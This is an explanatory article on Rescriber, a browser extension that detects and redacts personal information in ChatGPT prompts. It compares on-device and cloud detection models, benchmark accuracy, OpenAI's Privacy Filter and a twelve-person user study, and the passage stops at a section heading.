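# Rescriber: a tool that helps people remove personal information from chatbot prompts

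## What is Rescriber, and how does it change a prompt before it is sent?

Rescriber is a Chrome extension that helps people remove personal information from a message before they send it to ChatGPT. It uses a language model to highlight names, addresses, health details and similar items in the draft. For each item, the user decides whether to keep it, swap it for a label such as [NAME1], or replace it with a vaguer phrase. The version most important for privacy uses Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that fits on a well-equipped laptop, so the draft does not have to go to an outside server for checking.

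Jijie Zhou, Eryue Xu, Yaoyao Wu and Tianshi Li of Northeastern University in Boston built the prototype and presented it in 2025 at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction. A later public version, available on the Chrome Web Store, uses a different detection model. Li last updated its *Rescriber* page there in April 2026.

### Why people share more than the task needs

*Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of people sharing more personal information than a task requires. One person asks for a one-day itinerary for New York City and includes a full street address, when the neighbourhood would do. Another wants an email to a colleague proofread and leaves in the colleague's email address, which is irrelevant to the task. Much of this happens because people paste in text they wrote for some other purpose and either overlook the surplus details or find them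 too tedious to remove.

The idea for the tool goes back to an earlier study that Li also worked on, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers read 200 ChatGPT conversations that users of a sharing extension had saved, and interviewed 19 chatbot users in July and August 2023. They found personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, phone numbers and locations, in 106 of the 200 conversations. They drew the sample from conversations that detection software had already flagged, so this figure doesn't show how common the habit is. One user pasted in code to fix that still contained two phone numbers. Another wanted advice on a housing complaint and pasted the whole correspondence, including a staff member's name, email address and phone number.

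In the interviews, 15 of the 19 participants said they cleaned up their prompts by hand in some way. Two of them deleted personal information from emails before asking ChatGPT to revise the text, then typed it back into the result. A third replaced the names of documents in a script with placeholders. Rescriber uses software to do nearly the same thing. Zhang and colleagues noted that doing this by hand is tiring and easy to forget, and they proposed a small model on the user's own machine that would either remind people of sensitive details or rewrite the text before it was sent. Rescriber is an attempt to build that model into a usable tool that lets the user choose what to change.

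How often people disclose personal information depends heavily on what one counts. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector of personally identifiable information (PII) over samples from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that users had agreed to share. They found PII in more than 70% of the queries, and even in 48% of translation requests, where one might not expect it. But the detector also flagged organisations, and many of the names came from stories and role-play. Almost 15% of queries touched on sensitive matters outside the usual PII categories, such as drug use or sexual preferences. This finding is more useful for a tool like Rescriber, because a filter that looks only for names and numbers would miss such disclosures.

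A stricter and more recent count comes from Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*. In August 2025 they collected conversations with ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot that users had made public through share links, excluding public figures and well-known places. Of the 100,342 conversations they analysed, 8,131, or about 8%, disclosed private data. Addresses were the most common type, with 3,429 detections, ahead of names with 1,492. Financial details made up about 4% of the problems, and health details and login credentials about 3% each. Mollaeefar and colleagues call their total a lower bound, since people presumably publish the chats they consider harmless. That seems reasonable, but the classifying model reached only 77.5% accuracy against expert labels, so the 8% figure is rough and could be too high or too low.

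In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2026) tested whether a task needs the personal details in its prompt, which neither count measures. They took real prompts with at least three personal items each, removed as much as possible, and restored detail step by step until the chatbot's answer was as good as its answer to the full prompt, as judged by GPT-4o. When GPT-5 answered the prompts, 85.7% of the items could be removed, another 8.6% could be replaced with a vaguer phrase, and only 5.7% had to stay as they were. The prompts were unusually rich in personal information, and the result depends on the model. With the smallest model they tried, the removable share fell to 19.3%. Still, the study is direct evidence that people using a strong chatbot could leave out most of the personal detail in such prompts without getting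 a worse answer.

### Data minimization, and what the tool guards against

The relevant principle is data minimization, which means disclosing only the personal data that a purpose requires. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes this principle in Article 5(1)(c), which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing.

The law places this duty on the organisation that handles the data. Zhou and colleagues want users to take part as well, partly because developers have trouble fulfilling it alone. When designing a system, developers often do not know how much information it will need, and they tend to collect extra for later analysis. People also disagree about how much is too much, so a single filter setting would not suit everyone. In the earlier interviews, one participant readily told ChatGPT her weight to get a diet and exercise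 plan, while another, making a similar request, gave a false figure.

Rescriber mainly addresses the risks of sending personal information to the company that runs the chatbot. The company holds a copy of each message, which a break-in could expose. It may also train new models on the conversation, and language models sometimes memorise pieces of their training text and reproduce them for strangers. A chatbot can also build a profile of the user to personalise its answers, as ChatGPT's memory feature does, and details from that profile can resurface in later replies. Removing a personal detail before sending the message reduces all of these risks because the company never receives it.

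This threat model excludes attribute inference, which means working out a personal fact, such as where someone lives, from text that never states it. Zhou and colleagues treat that as a separate problem, so the tool deals with what a user states outright and does not protect against what the rest of the message implies.

The same threat model explains why it matters where the detection model runs. The team built a second version of Rescriber around GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and used it as a benchmark for how well a small model could do. That version has to send the unedited draft to OpenAI to check it.

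Rescriber has three design goals. First, users should be able to see the protection, so the text box shows exactly what will be sent, whereas users can't see a company clean up the data it stores. Second, the tool should not make ChatGPT's answers worse or add much work, since convenience is a large part of why people overshare. Third, it should be flexible enough for people who want different things from it.

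Before Rescriber, *Casper* (2024) introduced a browser extension that filtered prompts on the user's device, using fixed rules, a conventional model for recognising names and a local language model for spotting sensitive topics. Its evaluation used 4,000 synthetic prompts. Rescriber mainly added an interface that lets users choose among several ways to handle each piece of personal information, and studies of people using it.

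### Finding the personal information

Detection starts when the user stops typing. The extension passes the draft to the language model with a fixed set of instructions. Small models tend to follow instructions less reliably when the input is long, so the Llama3-8B version first splits long messages into pieces.

The instructions cast the model as an expert in cybersecurity and data privacy and give it a list of things to look for. In outline there are thirteen categories:

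- names, physical addresses, email addresses and phone numbers
- official identifiers such as passport numbers, and online ones such as usernames, passwords and keys
- places, organisations, and dates, times or durations
- demographic attributes, among them age, nationality, religion and sexual orientation
- health information, financial information and educational records

The list is deliberately broad. It covers details that identify someone on their own, such as a passport number, and details that do so only in combination with other facts, such as an age or a city. It also covers information that people may want to keep private even when it doesn't identify them, such as a diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues added health, finances and education to the more usual PII types because sector-specific American privacy laws regulate them.

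Another addition keeps the model from flagging every proper name by requiring that the information concern a real person outside a public context. Taylor Swift's name in a question about pop music should not be flagged, but a famous name can still count as private in a private setting. The paper's example is an email from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to a colleague. The model therefore has to judge context, which a rule that matches patterns of letters and digits cannot do. The instructions also tell it to include details that do not identify a specific person and to return each item in its smallest possible unit.

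The result is a structured list that pairs each item with its category. For the itinerary request, a correct list would contain the street address with the label ADDRESS. The extension turns each label into a numbered placeholder, so two people in one conversation become [NAME1] and [NAME2]. It stores the table linking placeholders to originals on the user's computer, where the user can delete it. A magnifier icon then appears in the corner of the page. Clicking it opens the highlighted text and a panel where the user can select items, choose what to do with them and undo the changes. If the user ignores the highlights, the message is sent as written.

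### Replacement, abstraction and write-back

Replacement, which the paper also calls redaction, swaps every occurrence of a selected item for its placeholder. It suits details that don't affect the answer, like the colleague's email address in the proofreading request. Rescriber finds each occurrence by searching for matching text, which can go wrong when one item contains another. Suppose a message mentions a child aged 15 and the year 2015. If the extension replaced "15" first, the year would become "20[AGE1]", and a later search for "2015" would find nothing. Rescriber therefore replaces items from longest to shortest, so "2015" is already gone when it searches for "15".

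Plain matching can also miss variants of the same item, which ordering does not fix. In pilot tests, the extension masked a person's first and last name but missed the same name with a comma between the two parts. The team gave the GPT-4o version an extra step that groups these variants. They left it out of the Llama3-8B version because it would have taken too much time and computing power.

Abstraction is for details that the answer depends on but doesn't need in full. An itinerary needs a starting point, so replacing the street address with "near Central Park" is more useful than deleting it. The extension sends the language model the message and the selected items, and instructs it to generalise those items and leave everything else unchanged.

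Zhou and colleagues give two versions of that instruction. In the main text, the model returns the whole message rewritten. In the appendix, it returns only pairs of original and replacement text, such as "CMU" and "a prestigious university" or "Today" and "Recently". Software can apply these pairs without changing any other words, whereas a model that rewrites the whole message may alter anything in it. One appendix example, a request for a thank-you letter to a therapist, appears to come from a whole-message rewrite. GPT-4o changed "i intellectualize everything" to "I tend to overthink things" and replaced a remark about legs that feel unsafe with "certain insecurities". These changes protect the writer but remove most of what would have made the letter personal.

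Write-back happens after ChatGPT answers. The extension shows the original items, highlighted, in place of any stored placeholders in the reply, so that the user can read and copy the text normally. It does the same on screen for the user's sent message. Hovering over a highlighted item shows the placeholder that ChatGPT received. Abstractions are not reversed, so a reply about a place "near Central Park" stays that way.

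A user can mix these treatments in one message. In Zhou and colleagues' introductory example, a student in South Korea asks how to handle a party with alcohol when her friend Jennie is allergic to it. She replaces Jennie's name, abstracts "20 years old" to "young adults", and keeps the country and the allergy because the advice would be useless without them.

### One email from start to finish

A made-up email from the user study shows the whole sequence. Emily Clarke, an assistant professor, writes to Martin after hearing his presentation on sustainable urban development. She mentions her background in environmental engineering, suggests green roofs, more community engagement, and data analytics to track resource use, and proposes a meeting. The participant, playing Martin, pastes the email into ChatGPT and asks for a suitable reply, adding that Martin is willing to cooperate.

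With Llama3-8B doing the detection, Zhou and colleagues record these changes between the original and the text that went out:

| In the original email | In the text sent to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Emily Clarke (sender line and signature) | [NAME1] |
| emily.clarke@templestate.edu | [EMAIL1] |
| martinj@silverplan.gov.us | [EMAIL2] |
| Wed 06/26/2024 13:05 | [TIME1] |
| Martin (greeting) | [NAME2] |
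| Temple State University | [AFFILIATION1] |
| TRB 113 (room) | [ADDRESS1] |
| "Dr." and "Assistant Professor" | unchanged |
| Her background in environmental engineering | unchanged |
| His presentation, her three suggestions, the proposed meeting | unchanged |

The message no longer contains anything that would let a stranger contact either person, but it still has many identifying details. It describes an assistant professor with a background in environmental engineering who attended a particular talk and approached the speaker afterwards, and anyone who was in the room might well recognise both of them. Most of these details are the substance of the email and are needed to write a reply, though keeping her academic title is harder to justify for that reason. Her field of study arguably belongs under educational records, but the published example doesn't show whether the model missed it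 or the participant chose to keep it.

After write-back, GPT-4o's reply opens "Hi Dr. Emily Clarke". It thanks her for her kind words, calls her background a perfect complement to the work, accepts all three suggestions and asks for a meeting the following week. The greeting is slightly stiff because [NAME1] stood for the full name, which left the model no surname to use alone. Its reply to the unedited email began "Hi Dr. Clarke".

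The signature came out less well. Write-back restored "Martin" from [NAME2], but below the name the reply ends with [POSITION], [AFFILIATION2] and [CONTACT INFORMATION], none of which Rescriber had created. Given a text full of bracketed labels, the model produced more in the same style, and [AFFILIATION2] even continues Rescriber's numbering. The stored table held only one affiliation, so write-back could not replace [AFFILIATION2], and the user would have to fill in or delete all three labels by hand. GPT-4o, used as a judge to compare the two replies, rated their format as similar and the content of the reply to the unedited email as slightly better.

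Write-back depends heavily on exact labels, as a second run of the same email with the GPT-4o version of Rescriber shows. The outgoing prompt contained descriptions such as "[Recipient's Contact Information Redacted]" instead of numbered placeholders. The extension could not match any of them, so the finished reply greeted "[Sender's Name]". In the same comparison, GPT-4o also answered the email with nothing removed, and it signed that reply "Martin Johnson" and added a telephone number, although the email contains neither the surname nor any telephone number.

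## Can a small model on a laptop find personal information well enough?

Rescriber can only offer to remove the personal information its model finds, so how well it works on a laptop depends on how much a small model misses. Zhou and colleagues measured this by comparing the Llama3-8B version with the cloud-based GPT-4o version, which has the same interface.

Llama3-8B needs compression to fit comfortably on a laptop. Its 8 billion parameters would take up about 16 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits each. The team used a copy that stores them at 4 bits each, which reduces the memory needed to about 4 gigabytes but usually makes the model slightly less accurate. Ollama, a free program for running language models on a personal computer, loads the compressed model and answers the extension's requests.

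Writing the list of findings is the slowest step, because a language model reads a draft quickly but writes only one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Zhou and colleagues therefore added streaming, so the extension highlights each item as soon as the model has written it. A later version could save more time by splitting long drafts into pieces and checking several at once.

### Accuracy on 240 samples

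For the accuracy test, the team drew 240 random samples from a public dataset by Ai4Privacy, an organisation that publishes synthetic texts for training and testing detectors. They matched the dataset's 54 types of personal information to Rescriber's categories, and two team members checked the labels by hand. They also tested Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detection toolkit, which combines pattern-matching rules with a conventional model for recognising names.

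| Detector | Precision | Recall | Missed per 100 personal items | Wrong per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o version | 0.94 | 0.88 | 12 | 6 |
| Llama3-8B version | 0.94 | 0.63 | 37 | 6 |
| Presidio | 0.69 | 0.68 | 32 | 31 |

Llama3-8B was nearly always right when it flagged something, but it missed more than a third of the personal information. Its recall had a standard deviation of 0.28 across messages, so it caught almost everything in some and little in others.

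Zhou and colleagues write that both language models outperformed Presidio, which is true of precision but not of recall. Llama3-8B's precision was 25 points higher than Presidio's, but it found slightly less of the personal information. F1, a combined score that is high only when precision and recall are both high, works out at about 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.75 for Llama3-8B and 0.68 for Presidio.

F1 weights the two kinds of error equally, though, and for this tool a miss does more harm than a false alarm. A user can quickly dismiss a wrong highlight, but an unflagged address will probably go to OpenAI. Participants in the user study also cared more about misses. Llama3-8B could remind users of details they had forgotten, but they couldn't rely on it to remove the personal information from a prompt.

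### Speed, and eight people's own computers

The team timed detection on three Apple computers and on a server with an NVIDIA L4 graphics chip. These are the average times in seconds:

| Machine | Llama3-8B, first item | Llama3-8B, full list | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M2, 24 GB of memory | 2.01 | 3.40 | 0.73 |
| Apple M4, 16 GB | 1.57 | 2.66 | 0.53 |
| Apple M1 Max, 64 GB | 0.66 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
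| NVIDIA L4 server, 24 GB | 0.67 | 1.16 | 1.73 |

GPT-4o took 1.41 seconds on average, so a powerful laptop could produce the full list faster than the cloud service did. On the M2, streaming cut the average wait for a first highlight from 3.40 seconds to 2.01. This is a 41% reduction, not the 69% reported in the paper. The error probably comes from dividing the time saved by the new wait instead of the original one.

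Streaming doesn't make the full list arrive sooner. On the M2, the slowest sample took almost 8 seconds, and a user who deals with the first highlight and then presses send could miss the later ones.

To find out whether people could run the model themselves, the team asked eight volunteers to install the Llama3-8B version with a manual and try it on a made-up email task. Four of the eight volunteers had no technical background. Each needed an Apple computer with an M-series chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory, and six had exactly 16.

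All eight people got it working. On a scale from 1 to 7, their median rating was 6.5 for comfort with the detection time and 5 for ease of use. The median was 6 for each of the other three statements: that the tool met their requirements, that it wasn't frustrating, and that they spent little time correcting things.

This is the only test in which the model ran on people's own machines; the main interviews used a cloud server. It shows that installation was manageable for people with the right hardware. But everyone in the test was under 35, and the hardware requirements excluded all Windows laptops and Macs with less memory.

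### The 2026 release

The public release of April 2026 detects personal information with Privacy Filter instead of Llama3-8B or GPT-4o, which both date from 2024. OpenAI released Privacy Filter that same month with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The model runs inside the user's browser, so OpenAI doesn't receive the text being checked.

This makes the tool much easier to install, because the user no longer needs Ollama or a particular kind of Mac. According to Li's Chrome Web Store page, the extension uses the computer's graphics chip where it can and the main processor otherwise, and detection works offline once the browser has downloaded the model.

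Li (2026) says that download is about 30–50 megabytes, both on the store page and in Rescriber's privacy policy. This can't be right for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which would take up about 750 megabytes even at 4 bits per parameter.

The main set of weights for OpenAI's *privacy-filter* is 2.8 gigabytes, according to the file list on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The tokenizer, a small supporting file used to split text into tokens, takes up 27.9 megabytes by itself. Li's figure may come from a mix-up with the 50 million parameters that the model uses for any one token. The computer still needs all 1.5 billion, since different tokens use different ones. Files made for browsers can be smaller, but a user should expect to download at least hundreds of megabytes.

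Hardly anyone has tried the release. The store page showed four users in mid-2026, and a later record by Extension Auditor, a site that catalogues browser extensions, showed the same number and no reviews. The count excludes anyone who installed the extension from its public source code, but it is not evidence of everyday use.

Rescriber.io offers a separate extension, also called Rescriber, that replaces personal details with placeholders too. It works on both ChatGPT and Claude, and Extension Auditor recorded two users for it. Its figures and features don't describe Li's tool.

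### How Privacy Filter works, and how well

Llama3-8B finds personal information by writing out a list, while Privacy Filter labels every token in the draft in one pass. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) explain that they replaced the final layer of a model that generates text. The new model scores each token of the input against 33 possible labels instead of predicting the next token.

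One of these labels means that the token isn't private. The other 32 combine eight kinds of personal information with four tags, which mark the beginning, inside, or end of an item, or an item that is a single token long. A last step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which prevents impossible results such as an item that ends before it begins. In the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", the model marks the first two words as a person and the last three as an address.

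This method suits a laptop well. The model labels text without generating any, so a message full of personal details takes no longer to process than one of the same length with none. It can also take in 128,000 tokens at once, so long drafts don't need to be split.

OpenAI reports 94% precision and 98% recall on PII-Masking-300k, another synthetic dataset from Ai4Privacy. That recall isn't directly comparable with Llama3-8B's 63%, because the two tests measured different things. OpenAI left out the dataset's categories that matched none of its eight labels, so the model lost no points for missing them. It also scored tokens, so finding most of a long address earned most of the credit, whereas Zhou and colleagues scored items. When de Bourcy and colleagues scored whole items, F1 dropped from 0.960 to 0.926. OpenAI's test also used different texts, about 48,000 of them in six languages.

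Detection scores depend heavily on the scoring rules. In an independent test, Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran several detectors on Ai4Privacy data and counted an item as found only if its boundaries were exactly right. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.54, compared with about 0.91 in Zhou and colleagues' test, and Presidio had 0.43, compared with 0.68.

Privacy Filter scored 0.86 in Uppala's test, twice Presidio's score. Llama3-8B beat Presidio by much less in the earlier test. The comparison is indirect, but it suggests that Privacy Filter detects the kinds of information it covers better than Llama3-8B does.

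Privacy Filter did much worse on other kinds of text. Uppala measured an F1 of 0.60 on customer-support messages. The model was excellent at finding email addresses (0.98) and phone numbers (0.92) but poor at finding names (0.39) and street addresses (0.30). Its overall recall was still 0.84, but fewer than half of its flags were correct under the strict rule.

F1 was 0.46 on synthetic medical questions, partly because that dataset counts only information about the person asking, so correctly detecting someone else's name is scored as a mistake. On financial documents, Privacy Filter instead missed about half of the personal information.

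The model also depends heavily on nearby clues. De Bourcy and colleagues tested it on short English texts in which a phrase such as "This is my home landline number" came before the item, after it or not at all. The model found 92% of phone numbers when the clue came first, 57% when it came afterwards and 32% when there was none. For addresses, the figures were 41%, 37% and 21%. This is a weakness for Rescriber because people often paste in email signatures, tables and contact lists, where numbers and addresses tend to appear without such clues.

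### What the eight labels leave out

Privacy Filter covers a narrower range of personal information than the prototype did:

| Prototype's category | Closest label in Privacy Filter |
|---|---|
| Names | private person |
| Street addresses, email addresses, phone numbers | one label for each |
| Official identifiers | account number (OpenAI counted passport numbers here) |
| Usernames, web addresses, passwords and keys | private person, private URL, secret |
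| Places | private address, if the location is specific and tied to a private person |
| Dates, times and durations | private date, if it identifies a private person |
| Financial information | account number, which doesn't cover salaries or investments |
| Organisations, such as employers and schools | none |
| Nationality, religion, sexual orientation and similar attributes | none |
| Health information | none |
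| Educational records | none |

In the email from Emily Clarke, the release could still hide the names and email addresses, but it has no label that covers Temple State University. In the question about the party in South Korea, it could hide Jennie's name but probably wouldn't flag the allergy. The store page suggests using the extension for "summarizing a medical question", but the model isn't trained to find a diagnosis, which may well be the most sensitive detail in such a question. Users of the release have to notice for themselves most sensitive disclosures of the kind that Mireshghallah and colleagues found outside the usual PII categories.

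The gap is also harder to close than it was in the prototype, where the categories were part of the written instructions and adding one meant adding a line of text. Privacy Filter's labels are built into the model, so changing them requires further training on labelled examples, though perhaps not many. When de Bourcy and colleagues adapted the model to a set of medical and legal questions, using a tenth of the training data raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.96. They adapted existing labels in that test rather than adding new ones, but they mention an internal version with a different label set.

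Abstraction seems to have disappeared as well. The store page and the privacy policy describe only replacement, and a model that only assigns labels can't write "a city in NY" in place of "Yonkers, NY". The policy does mention a stored log of "replace/abstract actions", which is probably left over from the prototype. Without abstraction, a user who wants to keep part of a detail has to reword it by hand.

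### Training a small model to look for more

A small model can learn to look for a much wider range of disclosures. In *Automated Annotation of Privacy Information in User Interactions with Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to find any phrase that reveals something new about the logged-in user to the chatbot company. The researchers were from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tencent and the University at Buffalo, and the data-mining conference KDD accepted the paper for 2026.

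This detector counts the user's opinions, preferences and intentions as private. In one example, the word "traveling" counts because it reveals the user's plans. Details about other people count only if those people are close to the user, so the detector would ignore some names that Rescriber is meant to flag.

To get enough training examples, the researchers had GPT-4o mark private phrases in about 250,000 messages in English and Chinese. GPT-4o worked in several steps, first deciding whether a message revealed anything private and then searching for phrases using a long list of categories. On 200 samples that people had also labeled, this procedure found 95% of the private phrases. A single request to GPT-4o, which is closer to how Rescriber's cloud version works, found only 65%. The GPT-4o version of Rescriber might therefore not match its benchmark recall of 0.88 under a broader definition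 of personal information.

Training raised the F1 of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters from 28% to 58% on the English messages, higher than the 51% of an untrained model with 72 billion parameters. The best trained model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 65%. Presidio scored 18%, since most of these disclosures contain no name or number for it to recognise.

In the university news article *New UB research addresses privacy leaks in digital conversations* (Richter, 2026), co-author Shaojie Tang says that small models with the right training can detect privacy risks better than much larger cloud systems. The results support a narrower claim, because the larger model in the comparison had no training for the task, while the small ones were trained on GPT-4o's labels and then also graded against GPT-4o's labels. Some of their lead may come from having learned the way GPT-4o labels text.

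Zeng and colleagues consider the accuracy too low for practical use. On English messages, their best model missed about 29 of every 100 private phrases, and about 40 of every 100 of its flags were wrong.

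## What happened when people used it?

Zhou and colleagues interviewed twelve ChatGPT users online while they tried both versions of Rescriber. In most attempts, people removed personal information and still got a reply they were happy with. They rated the two versions about equally, even though they removed only half as much with the Llama3-8B version as with the GPT-4o version.

### Twelve people, four sessions each

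The team recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The recruitment message didn't mention privacy, but the screening survey asked about it, and only people with some privacy concerns about ChatGPT could continue. Of the 275 people who answered, 105 had such concerns and were willing to be interviewed. The team picked 28 of them at random, and 12 completed the one-hour interview for $20 each.

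Eleven of the twelve participants said they had already tried to limit what they told ChatGPT. The study therefore tested the tool mostly on people who already wanted something like it, and can't show whether other people would use it.

Each person worked through two prompts, once with each version, which made four sessions. One prompt came from the participant's own ChatGPT history. The team supplied the other, giving each of these tasks to four people:

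- reply to the email from Emily Clarke
- find patterns in a table of eleven trips, which listed each traveller's name, age, gender, nationality and costs
- write a thank-you letter to a therapist at a treatment centre

The researchers called the versions "Model 1" and "Model 2" and explained the difference only at the end. However, the survey form in the paper's appendix lists them as "Cloud-based" and "On-device". Participants who saw those labels could have guessed which version was supposed to be more private.

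Half the participants were meant to start with each version, so that practice wouldn't favour either one. The moderator got the order wrong for one person, which left seven people starting with GPT-4o and five with Llama3-8B. The imbalance probably made little difference.

In the study, the "on-device" version of Rescriber ran Llama3-8B on a rented Google Cloud server so that people could take part whatever computer they owned. Participants controlled a researcher's laptop remotely and used the researcher's ChatGPT account. The interviews therefore tested the small model's suggestions, but not how well it runs on a laptop.

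One version of the tool sent drafts to OpenAI and the other sent them to the team's server, but one participant praised the tool's privacy, saying, "I assume that the extension is running itself locally".

### How much they removed

Participants could try each prompt more than once. The table gives the average number of items removed in satisfactory attempts, meaning those where the participant was content with ChatGPT's reply.

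| Prompt | Satisfactory attempts | Items replaced | Items abstracted | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 8 of 9 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Travel table | 7 of 8 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 30.0 |
| Letter to a therapist | 9 of 9 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Participant's own prompt | 25 of 32 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Of the 58 attempts, 49 (84%) were satisfactory, which is good evidence that people can remove some information from a prompt without spoiling the answer. But the results were weakest for the most realistic prompts, which used people's own text. In those, people removed little more than one item per successful attempt, and 22% of attempts failed, compared with 8% for the supplied tasks.

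Part of the reason is that people brought prompts that weren't very sensitive. They told the interviewers about using ChatGPT for family legal matters, medical arrangements and retirement savings, but many didn't want to show those conversations to a researcher in a recorded session. The study therefore has little evidence about the prompts for which Rescriber would be most useful.

With the GPT-4o version, people removed an average of 8.0 items per satisfactory attempt, 7.4 by replacement and 0.6 by abstraction. With the Llama3-8B version, they removed an average of 4.1, 2.6 by replacement and 1.5 by abstraction. The overall difference between the versions is in the same direction as in the benchmark results.

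The size of the gap may depend heavily on one task, though. The travel table accounts for about 70% of all the items removed in satisfactory attempts. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues published, the Llama3-8B prompt was missing only the travellers' names, while the GPT-4o prompt was also missing ages, genders, most destinations and some nationalities. That difference, repeated over eleven rows, would be enough to create a large gap between the averages, so 8.0 and 4.1 are a poor guide to results for an ordinary email.

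### Whether the replies got worse

Participants' satisfaction is a fairly loose test, because someone may be content with a reply without knowing that a better one was possible. The team therefore also had GPT-4o compare ChatGPT's reply to the original prompt with its reply to the edited prompt after write-back. GPT-4o scored format and content separately on a five-point scale, where 3 meant the replies were similar and 1 or 5 meant one was far better.

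These are the verdicts in the six comparisons that the team published in full:

| Task | Version | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | GPT-4o | original slightly better | original far better |
| Email | Llama3-8B | similar | original slightly better |
| Travel table | GPT-4o | similar | similar |
| Travel table | Llama3-8B | similar | original slightly better |
| Letter to a therapist | GPT-4o | similar | original far better |
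| Letter to a therapist | Llama3-8B | similar | original slightly better |

Editing the prompt never improved the reply, and in five of the six cases it made the content at least slightly worse. The replies to the unedited prompts were judged "far better" in two cases, the email because the tool failed to put the removed details back, and the therapist letter because its details had been made much more general.

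Placeholders did the most direct damage in the travel table, where they replaced the values ChatGPT was supposed to analyse. In an email, a name is mostly a label, and write-back can restore it afterwards. After the GPT-4o version hid all but three of the destinations, ChatGPT said it could draw only limited conclusions about where people went. It also left Americans out of its list of nationalities, because "American" had become [NATIONALITY1], and it didn't count the men and women.

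The chatbot could have counted them, since everyone of the same gender had the same placeholder. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of answer overly conservative and suggest showing the chatbot examples of how to work with placeholders.

Oddly, the AI judge rated this reply as similar to the original, but gave a lower rating to the reply to the travel prompt from which only names had been removed. One explanation is that both replies in the first pair contained mistakes. Seven of the trips lasted a week, but the reply to the edited prompt gave the number as eight, and the reply to the original left out a ten-day trip to Sydney. An AI judge's individual ratings are noisy, so these six are better treated as examples than as measurements.

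The therapist letter also shows that a replacement can spoil a response without protecting anyone. Llama3-8B had flagged the word "she" as a name, so the prompt sent to ChatGPT contained [NAME2] instead. ChatGPT used the placeholder as the therapist's name, and when Rescriber restored the original word, the greeting became "Dear she". The prompt still included the 35-day stay at the treatment centre and the type of therapy.

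### Similar ratings for unequal protection

After each session, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the medians, with the p-value for the difference between the versions:

| Statement | GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reduces disclosure of unnecessary information | 5 | 5 | 0.44 |
| It reduces disclosure of my personal information | 5 | 4.5 | 0.13 |
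| I have fewer privacy concerns when using it | 5 | 4 | 0.15 |
| I would use it | 5 | 5 | 0.61 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were equal. Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and none of these p-values was. Zhou and colleagues conclude that users' perceptions of the two versions were "on par".

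The test can't support that conclusion, because with twelve people only a lopsided result would reach significance. If nine people had preferred GPT-4o and three had preferred Llama3-8B, a simple sign test, which counts how many people favour each side, would give a p-value of about 0.15, and the result would still have counted as "no significant difference".

To show that the versions were equal, the team would have had to decide in advance what difference was too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Where the medians differed, GPT-4o had the better one.

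Still, the two versions' ratings were much closer than the amounts of personal information people removed with them. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that users had no complete list of the personal information in their prompts to judge the tool against, so they noticed what it highlighted and compared that with having no help at all. One participant called either version "a massive step up" from ordinary ChatGPT.

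A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) gave ten computer science students a copy of ChatGPT's interface and tasks such as drafting emails and searching contracts. They didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy until the end. In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of personal information, with an option to mask each item. The researchers built the panel to recognise every name, address and social security number in the task materials but to ignore health and financial details.

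The panel had a note saying that its list might be incomplete, but only one student looked for personal information it hadn't flagged. Four others noticed unflagged details, including a bank account number, or realised there might be some, but did nothing. If people trust a detector this much, their satisfaction with it is weak evidence of how much personal information it finds.

The experiment also offers evidence on whether people need to care about privacy beforehand. Eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about it without the panel, but when the panel was present, eight of the nine who tried to send flagged information masked at least some of it. The condition with the panel always came second, so practice may have contributed, and the panel's detector was perfect on the items it covered, which no real detector is. Still, the change was large, and the students hadn't come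 to test a privacy tool.

### What won and lost people's trust

In the Rescriber interviews, people reacted differently to false detections and missed items. One participant was not bothered when the tool labeled "therapist" as a name. But a missed item could end people's trust in the tool altogether. "It loses all of its reputability with me right away," said a participant after it failed to flag something he had expected it to catch. Another said that having to reread the whole message for missed items would be "twice the work".

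These reactions are somewhat at odds with the high ratings for Llama3-8B, which missed more than a third of the personal information in the benchmark. This is probably because missed information reduces users' trust only when they notice it.

Inconsistent results also caused problems. GPT-4o can give different answers to the same input even on its most predictable setting, and one participant became sceptical when it flagged a detail on the second run but not on the first. Another saw it replace "KCMO", short for Kansas City, Missouri, with "major city in Midwest" and later with "my city". Llama3-8B gives the same answer to the same input on that setting, and one participant praised this. Both versions of the tool could still give different results for a partial draft and the full message.

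Some people preferred Llama3-8B because it followed its instructions less strictly. It flagged one participant's height and weight, which aren't in the list of categories and which GPT-4o had not flagged. He thought that being 6 foot 3 or weighing 200 pounds revealed little alone, but that the two together painted "a different picture". The benchmark doesn't count such finds, so it understates this advantage of Llama3-8B. Others found GPT-4o more thorough, and participants had no consistent preference between the two models.

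Five participants, including the man with the height and weight, thought that hiding one or two key details was enough to stay anonymous. Nobody tested whether that was true, and it's a risky assumption, especially for someone whose remaining details are unusual.

### When a vaguer phrase was worse

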